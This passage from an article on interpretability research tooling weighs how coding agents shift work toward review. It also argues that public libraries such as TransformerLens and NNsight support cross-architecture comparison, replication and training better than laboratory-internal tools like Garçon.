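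Using agents to write code shifts the work from writing to checking, as TransformerLens's long list of unchecked models shows. In the month after version 3.0, Larson mainly aimed to deal with bugs and the contributions still waiting for review. If agents make contributions easier to write, maintainers will have more of them to review. A program that an agent writes for one group also has no other users to notice its mistakes.

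Coding agents probably narrow the tooling gap between academics and laboratories for routine tasks such as saving activations from a new model. But laboratories have the same agents, as well as engineers who can check the results on large clusters. Agents also can't give academics the GPUs or the access to closed weights that they lack.

### What public tools do better

Public libraries have to work with models from many developers, so they are better suited to comparing different model designs. *Architecture, Not Scale*, for example, compares attention designs, and its acknowledgements thank the community for releasing TransformerLens. Someone using Garçon at Anthropic could study how a model's size affects a circuit, but might not have models with all the designs that outsiders can download.

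Public tools also let outside researchers check a result. A replication team can download the same weights and library the original researchers used and try to find out why its numbers differ from theirs. Having many users helps expose errors too, as the comparisons for interp-engine did.

Laboratories also benefit from this work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied on TransformerLens and Neuronpedia for parts of their releases. Public tools also help train people the laboratories later hire. Callum McDougall, who has written materials for the ARENA training programme, calls TransformerLens invaluable to its creation, and the course also includes a tutorial on NNsight. New Anthropic employees can learn Garçon only after they join, but they may already have used its public counterparts for months.
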